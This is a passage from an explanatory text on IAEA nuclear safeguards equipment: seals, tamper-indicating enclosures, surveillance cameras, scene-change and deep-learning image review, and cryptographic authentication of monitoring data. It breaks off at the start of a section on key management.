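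A good seal is easy to check, hard to open and restore, and hard to replace with a copy. Ease matters because inspectors often fit and check seals close to radioactive material, where every extra minute adds to their dose. According to White and colleagues, the Agency's requirements include a unique identity that nobody can reproduce and a wire that nobody can remove and replace unnoticed. They say that the many commercial loop seals do not meet the Agency's standards.

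### The parts of a sealing system

Every sealing system has a container, an attachment and a seal body. In the example of the uranium powder, the drum was the container and the wire was the attachment. Someone can breach any one of the three parts and leave the other two intact.

| Part | Examples | Possible breach | What inspectors examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | drum, cask, equipment cabinet | a hole or new weld away from the lid | walls, base, hinges and welds |
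| Attachment | steel wire, optical fibre, bolt | a repaired cut, or enough slack to open the lid | the whole length, its route and its tightness |
| Seal body | metal cap, electronic housing | opening and reclosing, or a copy | the identity and condition of the body, against a record from the day of fitting |

Inspectors also seal items that do not contain nuclear material, including their own cameras, cabinets and working papers. The IAEA's 2014 photo essay *Equipment Used in Safeguards* shows a bolt sealed so that inspectors can confirm that the door, crane or other equipment it holds has not moved.

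### Random features as fingerprints

A serial number identifies a seal, but anyone with a set of punches can stamp the same number on another piece of metal. Designers therefore add random features that even the manufacturer cannot reproduce. The inspector records these features when fitting the seal and later checks them against the record. For example, inspectors ship sample vials to a laboratory in plastic containers that acquire a random swirl during moulding. The laboratory has to cut the container open to reach the vial, and compares the swirl with a stored image.

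Randomness can produce an enormous number of patterns. If a seal has 60 optical fibres and closing it blocks a random half of them, the number of possible patterns is

60! ÷ (30! × 30!) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷

A forger can look at the original seal and try to copy it, so protection against forgery depends on how hard it is to put every fibre in the right place. The number of possible patterns is a poor measure of that difficulty, although it means that two seals will practically never match by accident.

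The feature must also stay the same for years, or the inspector will reject genuine seals. *A New Concept for Safeguarding and Labeling of Long-Term Stored Waste* (Chernikova and Axell, 2014) reviews the problems that testers found with two kinds of tag. One was a patch of transparent adhesive with reflective particles scattered through it. Its images deteriorated, its reader was hard to calibrate consistently, and corrosion led to false rejections. The other was the container's own weld, whose internal structure gives a distinctive ultrasonic echo. Testers had trouble reproducing the echo, and the result depended partly on who took the reading.

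Inspectors can accept a looser match to allow for ageing, but this makes seals easier to forge. A stricter standard produces more false alarms. The Agency verified over 17,000 passive seals (seals without electronics) in 2021, according to Wagman's *Small device, big effect* (2022). If it had wrongly rejected 1 per cent of them, inspectors would have had about 170 false alarms to follow up.

Electrical properties can also provide a fingerprint. Nextgov's *Physical security tech goes nuclear* (2015) describes a Sandia National Laboratories prototype, slightly larger than a credit card, that uses the tiny defects present in all manufactured electronics, a feature known as a physical unclonable function. Lifting or sliding the device changes its electrical resistance, so the same property both identifies the seal and shows tampering.

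### The metal cap

The Agency's most common seal began as a US Internal Revenue Service seal. Richter recounts that the Agency was using it by the autumn of 1966 and that Brookhaven National Laboratory later strengthened it with solder. It became known as the Type E seal, and the Agency has modified it several times since.

The seal is about the size of a coin and has a metal base and a double copper cap. Before it leaves Vienna, staff scratch the inner surfaces at random, add smears of solder and photograph the result. The inspector passes a multi-strand wire around or through the item to be sealed, brings the ends together inside the seal and snaps the cap onto the base. At the next inspection, the inspector examines the container and the wire, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters, where specialists open it and compare the markings with the photographs. The Agency has also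 put small pieces of glass that register radiation inside the cap, to detect irradiated material passing along a route it should not have taken.

Specialists compare the markings by eye, which the Agency's handbook calls very labour-intensive. The IAEA has put the number of caps at about 16,000 a year. If each took 15 minutes to examine, they would occupy more than two people full time. Nuclear Engineering International reports that substantial costs led the Agency to look for an alternative.

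A more serious weakness is delay. The inspector has already fitted a new seal and left by the time a specialist in Vienna discovers that the old one was a copy. For material with a one-month timeliness goal, a few weeks of transport and examination use up most of the time available. The seal also cannot show when someone opened it, so a breach could have happened at any time since the previous visit.

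Inspectors can use adhesive seals for up to 24 hours, the limit set in the Agency's handbook. These seals deform visibly if someone peels them off and sticks them back.

### COBRA fibre-optic seals

The COBRA seal uses a loop of many plastic optical fibres instead of a wire. Closing the seal body cuts some of the fibres at random. The inspector shines a light into the ends and photographs the pattern of bright and dark points. On a later visit, she takes another photograph with the same equipment and compares the two. To avoid detection, anyone who had cut the loop would have to rejoin the fibres so that each bright point reappeared where it was before.

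The COBRA V version has a second fingerprint, formed by reflective metal particles that the manufacturer mixes into the plastic body before it sets. They appear in the same photograph as the fibres. Because the particles run through the body, drilling into it would disturb them.

Inspectors can verify a COBRA seal on site and leave it in place. The seal is passive, so it does not record the time of a breach. Strong radiation is also a problem, and the earlier European comparison of seals for a spent fuel cask gave COBRA a lower rating because of it. In 2014 about 1,000 COBRA seals were in the field, while the Agency was using about 20,000 metal caps a year.

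### Ultrasonic seals for underwater use

Spent fuel under several metres of water needs a different seal design. Inspectors can replace one of the lid bolts on a fuel container with a sealing bolt, which contains a random arrangement of metal discs and a pin that breaks when someone tries to remove the bolt.

To check the bolt, the inspector lowers a reader onto it. The reader sends pulses of ultrasound through the metal, the discs reflect them, and software compares the pattern of echoes with the one recorded at installation. If the pin has broken, the inspector can still identify the bolt from the discs' echoes and so tell a damaged original from a substitute. This matters because an accident would leave the original in place.

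The European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Sandia each developed an ultrasonic system for the fuel of boiling water reactors. Richter reports that both worked when tested together at the Kahl experimental reactor in Germany. The Agency later used sealing bolts on stacks of fuel bundles from Canadian CANDU reactors and on containers of fuel from light-water reactors. Radiation does not affect the bolts, and they can last for decades.

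The main limitation of sealing bolts is that they only work on containers with a lid or frame that a bolt can hold shut. An operator who cut through the side would leave the bolt intact. Like a metal cap seal, the bolt does not record when a breach occurred, so inspectors who read it once a year may have to account for the full year.

### Electronic seals that record every opening

Electronic seals are active seals, with batteries and circuits that monitor the loop continuously and record when it is opened. Researchers at Jülich in Germany designed the first one the Agency used, the Variable Coding Sealing System (VACOSS), in the late 1970s, but it entered use only after 1990. It sent pulses of light around a fibre-optic loop and stored a record of each opening and closing, which an inspector could read with a handheld computer. The Agency began to withdraw it in 2006, and by 2011 the manufacturer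 no longer supported it.

Its successor, the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), tests its loop with a light pulse about eight times a second. The camera that watched the drum of uranium powder took one picture every five minutes, and an EOSS seal would check its loop 2,400 times between pictures. The fibre's light-carrying core is nine thousandths of a millimetre across, and according to the 2011 handbook, there was no known way to splice it between two pulses. The loop can be more than a kilometre long, so one seal can secure several containers or a large piece of equipment.

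An electronic seal's record of openings is useful even when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose an operator needs to enter a sealed store for maintenance and declares that the door was open from 09:10 to 09:40 on 14 May. Opening the door would break a metal cap seal, and the inspector would have to come back to fit another. With an electronic seal, she can compare the declared times with the recorded ones. The record shows only that the door was open, not what the workers did inside, but a camera may cover that.

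Small switches in the seal's housing detect an opened lid, and a foil of very fine wires lines the entire inside, so that a drill would break at least one wire. If the lid opens or a wire breaks, the seal erases its cryptographic keys and can no longer produce valid records. An emergency battery that lasts about ten years keeps this response working if the main batteries, which last about two years, run out or someone removes them.

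Electronic seals cost more than metal ones, need power and tolerate radiation less well. They also tie the Agency to a supplier, as it learned with VACOSS. Their main advantage is that the operator or state officials can attach them, provided an inspector verifies the seal before anyone detaches it. Demand for such arrangements will grow. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) considers the planned Swedish repository for spent fuel, where roughly every day for several decades workers will seal transport casks and remove the seals on arrival. Sending an inspector each time would heavily burden the Agency.

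### Replacing the metal cap and EOSS

The Agency is now replacing both its most common passive seal and its main electronic one. It first tried to improve the metal cap, and in 2011 it was developing a laser method to read each cap's texture automatically and an electrical probe to detect damage in the wire. Later it invited outside ideas for a better loop seal, asking among other things whether inspectors could check the seal's authenticity without breaking it. In 2020 it published about 40 requirements. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021), written by Agency staff, describes the difficulty as balancing cost, security and ease of use in a seal that had become "ingrained into the culture of Safeguards".

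The result was the Field Verifiable Passive Seal. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, has unique patterns etched into its surfaces and needs no tools, batteries or maintenance. Inspectors take three reference photographs when they fit the seal. On the next visit they photograph it again with a reader that has its own lens and lighting, and compare the images on the spot. When the IAEA demonstrated the seal to governments in 2022, it explained that the reader also stores the place, the time and the name of the person who fitted or checked the seal. The IAEA had previously recorded these details by hand. It was producing the seal for pilot use that year. In July 2024 the IAEA said the new seal was "starting to replace" the metal cap, and a year later it still called the replacement gradual.

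In-field checking removes most of the delay that weakens the metal cap, but it also leaves the same seal in place after each check. An inspector has to destroy a metal cap to check it, so every check puts a fresh seal on the container. White and colleagues recommend replacing seals regularly, since an intruder has longer to plan an attack on a seal that stays in place. The new seal can remain for years, so regular replacement now has to be planned.

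The electronic replacement is the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal. "Asymmetric" presumably refers to the type of cryptography it uses. The IAEA finalised the design of a wireless version in 2024. By 30 June 2025, according to the IAEA, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal had been installed in eight facilities in four states. That is a small share of the more than 1,300 facilities and other locations under IAEA safeguards, although many of those do not need electronic seals.

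White and colleagues were developing a different passive seal, the "Puck", at the same time, and their results show how hard the Agency's requirements are to meet. The Puck is a transparent disc 30 millimetres across, filled with pieces of coloured gel that contain an oxygen-sensitive chemical. If someone drills into the disc or pulls out the wire, air enters and the contents turn black. The coloured pieces settle at random, so their pattern also identifies the seal.

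The disc survived drops from three metres and a load of about 160 kilograms. Five of 83 prototypes turned black without being attacked, one when it left the oxygen-free box where the team assembled it and four when the team threaded the wire. An inspector could discard those. Ageing was a more serious fault. After three or four months at room temperature, an untouched Puck could be dark enough to look as if someone had opened it. The team traced the problem to the soft plugs through which the wire passes. Discs without plugs took longer to darken, but they have no opening for the wire and so cannot work as loop seals.

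### Enclosures for instruments

A seal on the door of an instrument cabinet does not show whether someone has cut a hole in the back. Smartt and Gastelum (2015), in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey*, describe enclosures that show tampering anywhere on their surface, not just at the opening. They note that enclosures are as important as seals but had received less attention from researchers.

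The simplest enclosures depend on a surface that is hard to repair. A cut through the oxide layer on anodised aluminium exposes bare metal, which has a different texture. Agency cabinets are powder-coated, which makes repairs more conspicuous. Another approach is to use a brittle material. Sandia and Savannah River National Laboratory built a ceramic seal body that breaks into fragments that would be hard to reassemble, and gave it a coating that fluoresces under ultraviolet light.

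Other enclosures have a thin electrically conductive layer or an optical fibre in the wall, which stops carrying its signal when a drill goes through it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has proposed wrapping an entire container in conductive fabric, with sensors to measure changes in the fabric's resistance. A sensor can also monitor conditions inside a box, for example by detecting light that enters a normally dark box through an opening. Because the box will be dark again once an intruder closes it, the sensor must store a record of the event where the intruder can't erase it.

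The choice between passive surfaces and active enclosures depends largely on the object's size and who owns it. Inspectors can examine an entire seal body under magnification, but not the walls of a room, and they may be unable to reach the back of a large cask. Passive surfaces need no power, but forklifts and tools scratch them in ordinary use, and someone has to decide whether each scratch is a sign of tampering. Active enclosures can send an alarm at once, but they cost more and need electricity, which may be unavailable under water or for long periods between visits.

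If the container belongs to the plant, the operator may not allow a special coating. Inspectors can instead check the container as it is with an eddy-current probe, which induces small electric currents in the metal and measures how they flow. Cutting, plugging or rewelding the wall changes the pattern of flow, and inspectors can detect the change if they have an earlier measurement to compare.

### Vulnerability assessments

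Independent assessors, including a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, have defeated many kinds of seal, some of them widely used. A seal can still make an attack harder and riskier, but an intact appearance is weaker evidence than it seems, especially against a state that can study samples of the same seal in its own laboratories.

According to the 2011 handbook, an independent entity assesses every authorised sealing system so that the Agency can correct weaknesses, but under the IAEA's more recent Glossary, the Agency's own specialists may also do the assessment before authorisation. Outside review seems preferable, because people who chose or designed a seal may share the assumptions that an attacker would exploit. Even a good assessment shows only that one team, in limited time, found no way to defeat the seal that the Agency considered unacceptable.

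Assessments also go out of date. Smartt and Gastelum warn that new technologies could help attackers defeat both seals and enclosures, and White and colleagues argue that the longer a design stays in service, the longer an attacker can exploit any weakness he finds. By that standard, the metal cap, which the Agency has used since the 1960s, is overdue for replacement. Replacing it is slow, however, because inspectors have to visit the containers to change their seals.

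Layers of protection help in the meantime. Suppose an attack on a seal has an 80 per cent chance of passing inspection. If a single seal on the door protects a store, the operator's chance of success is 80 per cent. If each container inside has its own seal and the operator has to open four of them, the chance that all four attacks pass is

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

This assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. An operator who has perfected a method on one metal cap will probably do as well on the next three, so the true figure could be much closer to 80 per cent. Using different types of seal would help, because a method that works on a copper cap is unlikely to work on a bundle of plastic fibres.

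Inspection procedures may matter as much as the seal itself. A seal with excellent markings is little better than a numbered tag if the inspector reads only the number. Inspectors can easily become careless because nearly every seal they check is intact. Standard photographs, a reader that compares them, and practice with deliberately attacked seals all help inspectors notice the rare one that has been tampered with. For the same reason, checking the container should be a required step with its own record.

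Williams, Britt and Humble (2015), in *A tamper-indicating quantum seal*, point out that a conventional fibre-optic seal relies on a secret pattern of light, which an intruder could in principle learn and imitate. Their seal is meant to remove this weakness by using pairs of entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked in a way that a substitute cannot reproduce. One photon of each pair stays in a protected fibre while the other travels around the loop, and a detector measures how strongly the two are correlated. An ideal authentic pair scores 1 on their scale, and unentangled photons cannot score above 0.5.

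In laboratory tests, Williams and colleagues calculated a more than 99.99 per cent chance of detecting false signals within ten seconds, with a false alarm rate of one in a billion. At that rate, a seal tested every ten seconds would give one false alarm in about 317 years. Lengthening the light's path by a third of a millimetre would bring the score below 0.5, which makes it very hard to reroute the fibre around a container. The test covers only the loop, so inspectors would still have to examine the container for holes.

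## Surveillance cameras and the review of their images

A safeguards camera has a narrower task than a security camera. Inspectors need to know whether an item large enough to matter has left a storage hall, but not who the people there are or what each of them is doing. A loaded cask of spent fuel may weigh more than 100 tonnes, and a still picture every few minutes is usually enough to show that such a large item has moved.

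A camera image does not show what is inside a cask. Fournier (2016), in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*, points out that cameras record movement but cannot measure radiation, so the IAEA often analyses their images together with data from radiation detectors. If the radiation level beside a door rises at 14:20, the inspector can check the images to see what was passing through the door at that time. She also compares the images with the operator's declarations, and a cask that leaves on a day other than the declared one needs an explanation.

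### Placement and interval

The cameras must cover every route by which an item could leave. According to Fournier, the IAEA installs them in storage areas, in and near spent fuel pools, and at all transit points through which nuclear material can pass. Some have fish-eye lenses for a panoramic view. A blind spot behind a column is acceptable if nothing can leave from there. Heavy items are easier to cover because only a crane can lift them, and the crane can reach only certain exits. One camera aimed at the crane's path and the loading hatch can therefore cover a hall even where casks block one another from view. This fails if someone makes a new opening in a wall, so inspectors also have to check the building.

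As with the drum of uranium powder, inspectors need at least two images of any removal to tell which way the item went. If the fastest possible removal takes 20 minutes, the longest safe interval is half of that, or ten minutes. Over 90 days, one camera then takes

6 per hour × 24 hours × 90 days = 12,960 images

The interval between images should depend on how long the item is in view, rather than on how long the whole removal takes. Suppose a removal takes 20 minutes, but the cask passes through the view of the camera at the door in four. That camera needs an interval of two minutes to record the cask at least twice, and it takes 64,800 images in 90 days. Widening the view or adding a second camera further back may be better than taking images more often.

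Fournier reports that intervals between images range from one second to ten minutes or more, with shorter intervals in enrichment plants and longer ones in stores. Gabor Hadfi, who led the IAEA's surveillance team, explained that infrequent images are enough where an operator would first have to install a crane, because that work would be visible. A camera with a one-second interval takes almost 7.8 million images in 90 days. Even so, the Agency prefers still images to continuous film because they use less battery power and are easier to process and analyse.

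A fixed interval is also predictable, so an operator could time a quick action, such as opening a drum, to fall between two images. Some early film cameras could take pictures at random intervals, which made such timing risky. Random intervals add little for slower removals, and the longest possible gap between images must still be no more than half the removal time.

### From film to digital cameras

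Early cameras could not always meet the interval rule because they ran out of film. The IAEA had no optical surveillance in its first decade, and by early 1976 it had about 60 systems, most of them adapted from commercial film cameras. Richter gives the capacity of several models. Dividing the 90-day inspection period by the number of pictures a model could take gives the shortest interval at which it could run for the whole period.

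| Camera | Pictures | Shortest interval over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Minolta XL-400 film camera, first models | 3,600 | 36 minutes |
| Minolta XL-400, later models | 7,200 | 18 minutes |
| Robot 35 mm film camera | 8,000 | 16 minutes |
| Psychotronic video system | 180,000 | 43 seconds |

None of these film cameras held enough film to run for three months and still guarantee two pictures of any 20-minute removal. Inspectors had to either return sooner to change the film or accept that they might have only one picture of a removal.

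Inspectors also had to develop the film, and some did so in the bathtubs and sinks of their hotel rooms, with mixed results, until Kodak's dry-process developer made this unnecessary. Some viewing machines burned a frame if the inspector stopped on it for too long.

Video removed the limit on capacity, but the first system needed a great deal of maintenance, and the Agency bought only about 30. By the late 1980s about 200 twin Minolta film units were in the field, and in early 1991 the Agency began routine use of a video system from Sandia to replace them. The new images were in black and white, whereas the film had been in colour, and inspectors had far more of them to review.

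Digital cameras followed. When Richter wrote in 2008, the IAEA's standard unit combined a low-power camera with a digital module called the DCM-14 inside a sealable housing. The module attached authentication data to each image. By mid-2025 the IAEA had almost finished switching to cameras that use the module's successors, the DCM-C5 and DCM-A1. Richter had expected frequent replacements because processors and storage media soon become obsolete.

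### Power, storage and triggers

The camera must keep working when the plant's electricity fails, and its images must survive if the connection to the rest of the system breaks. Today's cameras can run on batteries for extended periods. Richter recommends storing the data in the same protected unit that produces them. A broken cable or a failed computer elsewhere in the plant then only delays the images. The Agency can also buy the equipment outside the protected unit as ordinary commercial products and have contractors repair it.

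For the year to June 2025, the IAEA reported availability above 99.9 per cent for its digital surveillance, electronic seals and unattended measuring systems, which it credited to duplicate components and preventive maintenance. The Agency defines availability as one minus the ratio of failures to uses of its systems, so the figure does not show how long each failure lasted. In the example of the sealed drum, a camera that failed for six hours left ample time for someone to move the drum.

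A working camera is also of little use in the dark. If the operator switches off the lights, the inspector will notice the black images but will not know what happened while the lights were off. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists "non-optical surveillance" and insensitivity to climate among the most important capabilities for future cameras.

Other instruments can trigger a camera. For example, a radiation detector can do so when the radiation level rises, and an electronic seal can do so when someone attaches or detaches it. An early American system also used sensors on cranes. Triggers allow a camera to record brief events that would fall between scheduled images, and they reduce the number of images of an empty room.

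A camera that records *only* when another instrument triggers it depends entirely on that instrument. If the trigger is a radiation detector, an operator who shielded fuel well enough to avoid setting it off would also prevent the camera from recording the removal. It is safer to take images at regular intervals and use triggers to add more, although this gives up most of the reduction in the number of images.

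### Scene-change software

Most cameras can now store more images than inspectors can review. A camera that records an image every ten minutes produces 12,960 images in 90 days, which take 7.2 hours to review at two seconds each. At that interval, 1,400 cameras, roughly the number the Agency has, would produce about 18 million images every 90 days. Reviewing them would take roughly 10,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 20 people. Many cameras use shorter intervals. Thomas, Passerini and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*, report that inspectors at some facilities spend several person-days reviewing a single month of surveillance.

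Scene-change software reduces the work by selecting images in which something has changed. In its simplest form, it compares each image with the previous one, point by point, within an area the inspector has marked. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, the software keeps the image for review. Richter reports that scene-change triggering can reduce the number of images by a factor of up to 20. At that factor, the 12,960 images would become about 650, which an inspector could review in 22 minutes.

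The factor of 20 applies to quiet places. Sandia built an early version in about 1981, a scanner that projected the film and copied each changed scene to a video disc. It worked well where little was happening, but in busy areas the disc often filled up and the review stopped. Later software has more storage but the same difficulty, because a worker walking past, a moving shadow or a ripple on the pool can change as many points in the image as a cask does. Raising the threshold removes some of these false alarms but makes the software more likely to miss a small or distant item.

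A camera that discards unchanged images saves storage and transmission, but nobody can recover those images later. If the camera instead keeps everything and software selects the images at the review station, an inspector who becomes suspicious can lower the threshold and look again. The German review station MORE, from the early 1990s, used this second method, and both the IAEA and the European inspectorate Euratom adopted it. Once images were on video, software could also check whether the camera had worked properly throughout the period.

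### Deep-learning review

Scene-change software detects only that something moved, while deep-learning software can also identify the object. Developers train a neural network on many images in which people have marked the casks, until it marks casks correctly by itself. The network then lists the images that contain a cask, so a passing worker no longer causes a false alarm.

Thomas and colleagues tested this idea on 2,384 surveillance images from 23 cameras at five nuclear facilities. They trained the YOLOv3 network on roughly 1,900 of the images and tested it on 475 others. The network reached a mean average precision of 92.9 per cent, and it did nearly as well with smaller training sets.

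This score combines recall, the share of casks that the software finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are correct. If a set of images contains 20 casks and the software marks 25 objects, 19 of them casks, its recall is 95 per cent and its precision 76 per cent. In safeguards, low precision wastes an inspector's time, and low recall could hide a diversion. Mean average precision summarises both over a range of settings, so a score of 92.9 per cent does not mean that the network missed 7.1 per cent of the casks.

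The score also applies to single images, while inspectors care about whole movements. A network that misses a cask in one image may find it in the next. If it missed one image in ten at random, it would miss both images of a removal only once in a hundred. But misses are rarely random, since a crane that hides part of the cask in one image will probably hide it in the next. The test images were also drawn at random from the same collection as the training images, so the score is weak evidence of how the network would perform with an unfamiliar camera. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* describes a related problem, in which test information leaks into development and makes the results look too good. It adds that performance needs continual checking in use, because the images may come to differ from those used in training.

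The next step was to recognise activities. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) describes a second kind of network, trained on video clips, that had some initial success in indicating when a cask entered or left a pool. It also proposes running the software as images arrive at headquarters, so that inspectors would not have to wait for results.

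By 2024 the Agency had a system of this kind for following casks from the pools of CANDU power plants to dry storage, which is a particularly laborious part of the review. The system runs automatically on dedicated servers, marks events in the review software and fills in a draft report for the inspector to check. Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, found its detection accuracy "far superior" to that of the usual motion detection. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning review at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The Agency reported a "substantial reduction" in inspectors' review time.

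Euratom is introducing a different tool across the European Union. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), it reduced the number of events needing close manual review in a six-month period from 700 to 11. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, explain that the tool has a separate model for each camera and area of interest. In each model, a large pretrained network extracts general features from the images, and a small classifier uses them to sort the images into relevant and irrelevant. Inspectors train the models themselves by labelling the images that the software selects as most useful to label, and the software extends those labels to similar images. The IAEA plans to add the tool to its own review software.

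The Joint Research Centre says that the tool still finds "everything that matters", but its announcement gives no miss rate. The time saved is not evidence that the rate is low, since a tool that discarded every image would save even more. One such period also has too few events to establish a low miss rate. Suppose all 11 events were real cask movements and a full manual review found that the tool had missed none. A tool that misses 24 per cent of movements would still find all 11 about one time in 20. The tool would have to find about 300 real movements without a miss to show, with the same confidence, that its miss rate is below 1 per cent.

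### Events that were not in the training images

Review software is easiest to test on routine movements, because operators make many of them, but a diversion might look quite different. An operator could put fuel in an unfamiliar container, cover a cask with a tarpaulin or take it out through a door that casks never use. Scene-change software would probably select these images, since something large moved. A network trained to find ordinary casks might not select them, in which case the inspector would never look at them. Software could therefore be more accurate on ordinary casks and still be worse at detecting a diversion.

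Developers often answer that inspectors remain in control. Thomas and colleagues describe their system as decision support, and the Joint Research Centre emphasises "full human oversight". Having a person interpret each event the software marks protects an operator from a false accusation, but it does much less to catch missed events unless the inspector also checks what the software rejected. If one of the 689 events that Euratom's tool set aside were important, an inspector who checked a random tenth of them would have only a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

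Training a separate model for each camera helps with differences between facilities. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review*, explain that facilities differ too much for one model to work at all of them, and that the images are too sensitive to send to outside companies for labelling. Their method lets inspectors choose what the model looks for, but inspectors still have to think of what that should be.

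Artificial images can supply examples that are rare in real life. In *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review*, Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira (2022) combined them with a pre-trained network and a few real images, and had promising results in a laboratory. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* presents Limbo, a similar collection of real and computer-generated images of uranium hexafluoride containers. Developers could use the same technique to show casks under tarpaulins or in the wrong doorway, but it would not cover a method of removal that nobody had imagined.

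Two other approaches depend less on a list of known objects. One is to train a network on normal activity and have it mark anything unusual. Thomas and colleagues had begun exploring this in 2021 and called the early results promising. But nuclear plants have many unusual but harmless days, such as when workers bring in scaffolding, so the false alarms may return. The other uses general models trained on images and text, so an inspector can search for an object by describing it. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration of such a tool during a training exercise. The tool processed the images overnight, and the participants liked the text searches when they saw the results on the last day.

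For now, the safest arrangement is to keep scene-change selection at the most important exits and use deep learning to rank the selected images for an inspector. This saves less time than letting the software discard images, but images of an unfamiliar container still reach a person. To test the arrangement, the Agency could have plant staff move dummy items in unusual ways, at times unknown to the inspectors and the software's developers. It could then compare what the software misses with what people miss. Human reviewers can miss removals too, because they have to concentrate for days on images in which almost nothing happens.

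## Authenticating equipment and data

Anyone who reviews images of a storage hall assumes that the images show that hall. The camera may have stood in the operator's building for three months, running on the operator's electricity, with no inspector present. If the state is diverting material, the operator's technicians have the time, tools and motive to interfere. The camera's tamper-indicating housing makes it hard to reach the electronics without leaving a trace. But the housing doesn't protect the data after they leave it on their way to Vienna, so inspectors also need a way to tell from the data whether anyone has altered them.

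### Authenticity, integrity, confidentiality and availability

Four properties of data are easy to confuse, and each needs its own protection.

| Property | Meaning for a camera image | Possible failure | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | it comes from the stated camera | the operator sends images from his own camera | a signature made with a key that only the stated camera holds |
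| Integrity | nobody has changed it | someone edits a cask out of the image | the same signature, which no longer matches |
| Confidentiality | only authorised people can see it | a thief intercepts it | encryption |
| Availability | inspectors have it when they need it | someone cuts the cable or the power | batteries, local storage and duplicate equipment |

The IAEA's Glossary combines authenticity and integrity under "authentication", and one digital signature normally provides both. Encrypted data, however, are not necessarily authentic. If the Agency gives out a key that cameras use to encrypt the images they send it, an operator can use the same key to encrypt a false image.

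Data can also be authentic without being secret. Richter describes a radio seal used in a plutonium store at Savannah River, in the United States, that authenticated its transmissions but did not encrypt them. An eavesdropper could learn that a container was still closed but could not fake the message.

Authenticating a camera and its data does not help if someone holds a photograph of the expected scene in front of the lens. In 2003 the Agency was developing a laser range finder for its cameras to counter such tricks. If the camera faced a wall 20 metres away and someone held a picture half a metre from the lens, the range finder would presumably measure the distance to the picture instead of the wall.

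### One image on its way to Vienna

Suppose a camera above a spent fuel pool takes an image at 14:20 on 9 June.

1. A module inside the camera housing turns the image into digital data and compresses them. It does this before signing, because any later change, however harmless, would invalidate the signature.
2. The module adds the time, the camera's identity and a running number. Without these, an operator could record a quiet day and send the same images again, with valid signatures, during a diversion.
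3. The module calculates a "hash", a short fingerprint of the whole record that changes if even one point in the image changes. It signs this fingerprint with a secret key.
4. It encrypts the record and keeps a copy inside the housing.
5. A computer elsewhere in the plant collects the record and sends it to Vienna, or an inspector carries it there on a disk.
6. Software in Vienna decrypts the record, recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the signed one. It also looks for gaps in the times and running numbers.

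If the comparison fails, the cause may be a transmission fault rather than tampering. Inspectors can then retrieve the copy from the housing and check it instead. A missing image number is harder to interpret if the copy is missing too, because valid signatures on images 8,206 and 8,208 are no evidence of what image 8,207 showed.

Because data are signed beside the sensor, they can then travel through ordinary cables, computers and networks. An operator who controls the collecting computer can delay, delete or damage records, but can't create a false record that passes the check in Vienna. The Agency can therefore leave that computer to contractors, while only its own staff may service the protected unit. According to the IAEA, the cameras it began to install in 2010 have a secure core that holds the critical electronics and the optical sensor, so the image forms inside the protected unit.

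### Detectors that stand apart from their electronics

Radiation detectors are harder to protect than cameras. A detector often has to be close to spent fuel or a reactor core, where radiation would damage the electronics that digitise and sign its data. The electronics may therefore be many metres away, connected by a cable that carries only unsigned electrical pulses. If the true rate jumps from 200 to 5,000 pulses a second as fuel passes, an operator who has spliced a pulse generator into the cable could keep sending 200. The electronics would then sign the false count, and it would pass every check in Vienna.

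For this reason, Richter treats the detector, the signal line and the electronics as each needing tamper indication. The IAEA runs signal lines through metal conduit, which inspectors have to examine along its whole length. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a prototype that electronically detects holes in the conduit and distinguishes them from vibration and accidental knocks. Another technique, time-domain reflectometry, sends a pulse down a cable and times the echoes, and a splice would produce its own echo. The IAEA was testing a system that uses this technique in mid-2025.

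The electronics can also monitor the detector. Richter describes an analyser, then under development, that would store the temperature and the detector's voltage and current with each measurement, since disconnecting or replacing the detector should change at least one of them. The analyser could take a measurement every second and store five days' worth (432,000) in case the collecting computer failed. An intruder who knew the normal values might imitate them, so the conduit is still needed.

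### Shared keys and public keys

In 2008, Richter described the electronic seal EOSS as authenticating its data with Triple DES, a shared-key method. The seal and the inspector's computer hold the same secret key, which the seal uses to calculate a code from each record. The computer repeats the calculation and checks whether the codes match. The method is fast and uses little battery power.

With a shared secret key, anyone who can verify a record can also forge one. If the Agency gave the operator the key to check the seal's records, the operator could write a false record with a valid code. The Agency therefore has to withhold the key and ask the operator to trust its reading of the seal. Every laptop that holds the key also becomes a target for anyone trying to steal it.

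Public-key methods separate verifying from signing. The camera or seal has a private key for signing, which never leaves it, and anyone may have the matching public key for checking. RSA, a widely used method, shows how this works. Suppose that an image has the fingerprint 4, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33:

Signing: 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16 when divided by 33

Checking: 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4 when divided by 33

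The signature is 16. The inspector recovers 4 from it and compares this with the fingerprint she calculates from the image. If someone had edited the image and its fingerprint were now 5, the two would not match, and the forger would need the 7 to make a new signature. Anyone can work out the 7 here, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real systems use numbers of 600 digits or more, or they use elliptic curves, a different kind of mathematics that needs shorter keys.

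With such a system, the Agency, Euratom, the state and the operator can all check the same record, but none of them can forge it. The system also protects the state, which can show that an incriminating image did not come from the camera. The Agency could fabricate such an image later only if it had kept a copy of the private key. The system requires more computation, which matters for a seal that must run for years on two small batteries.

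### Key management and erasure

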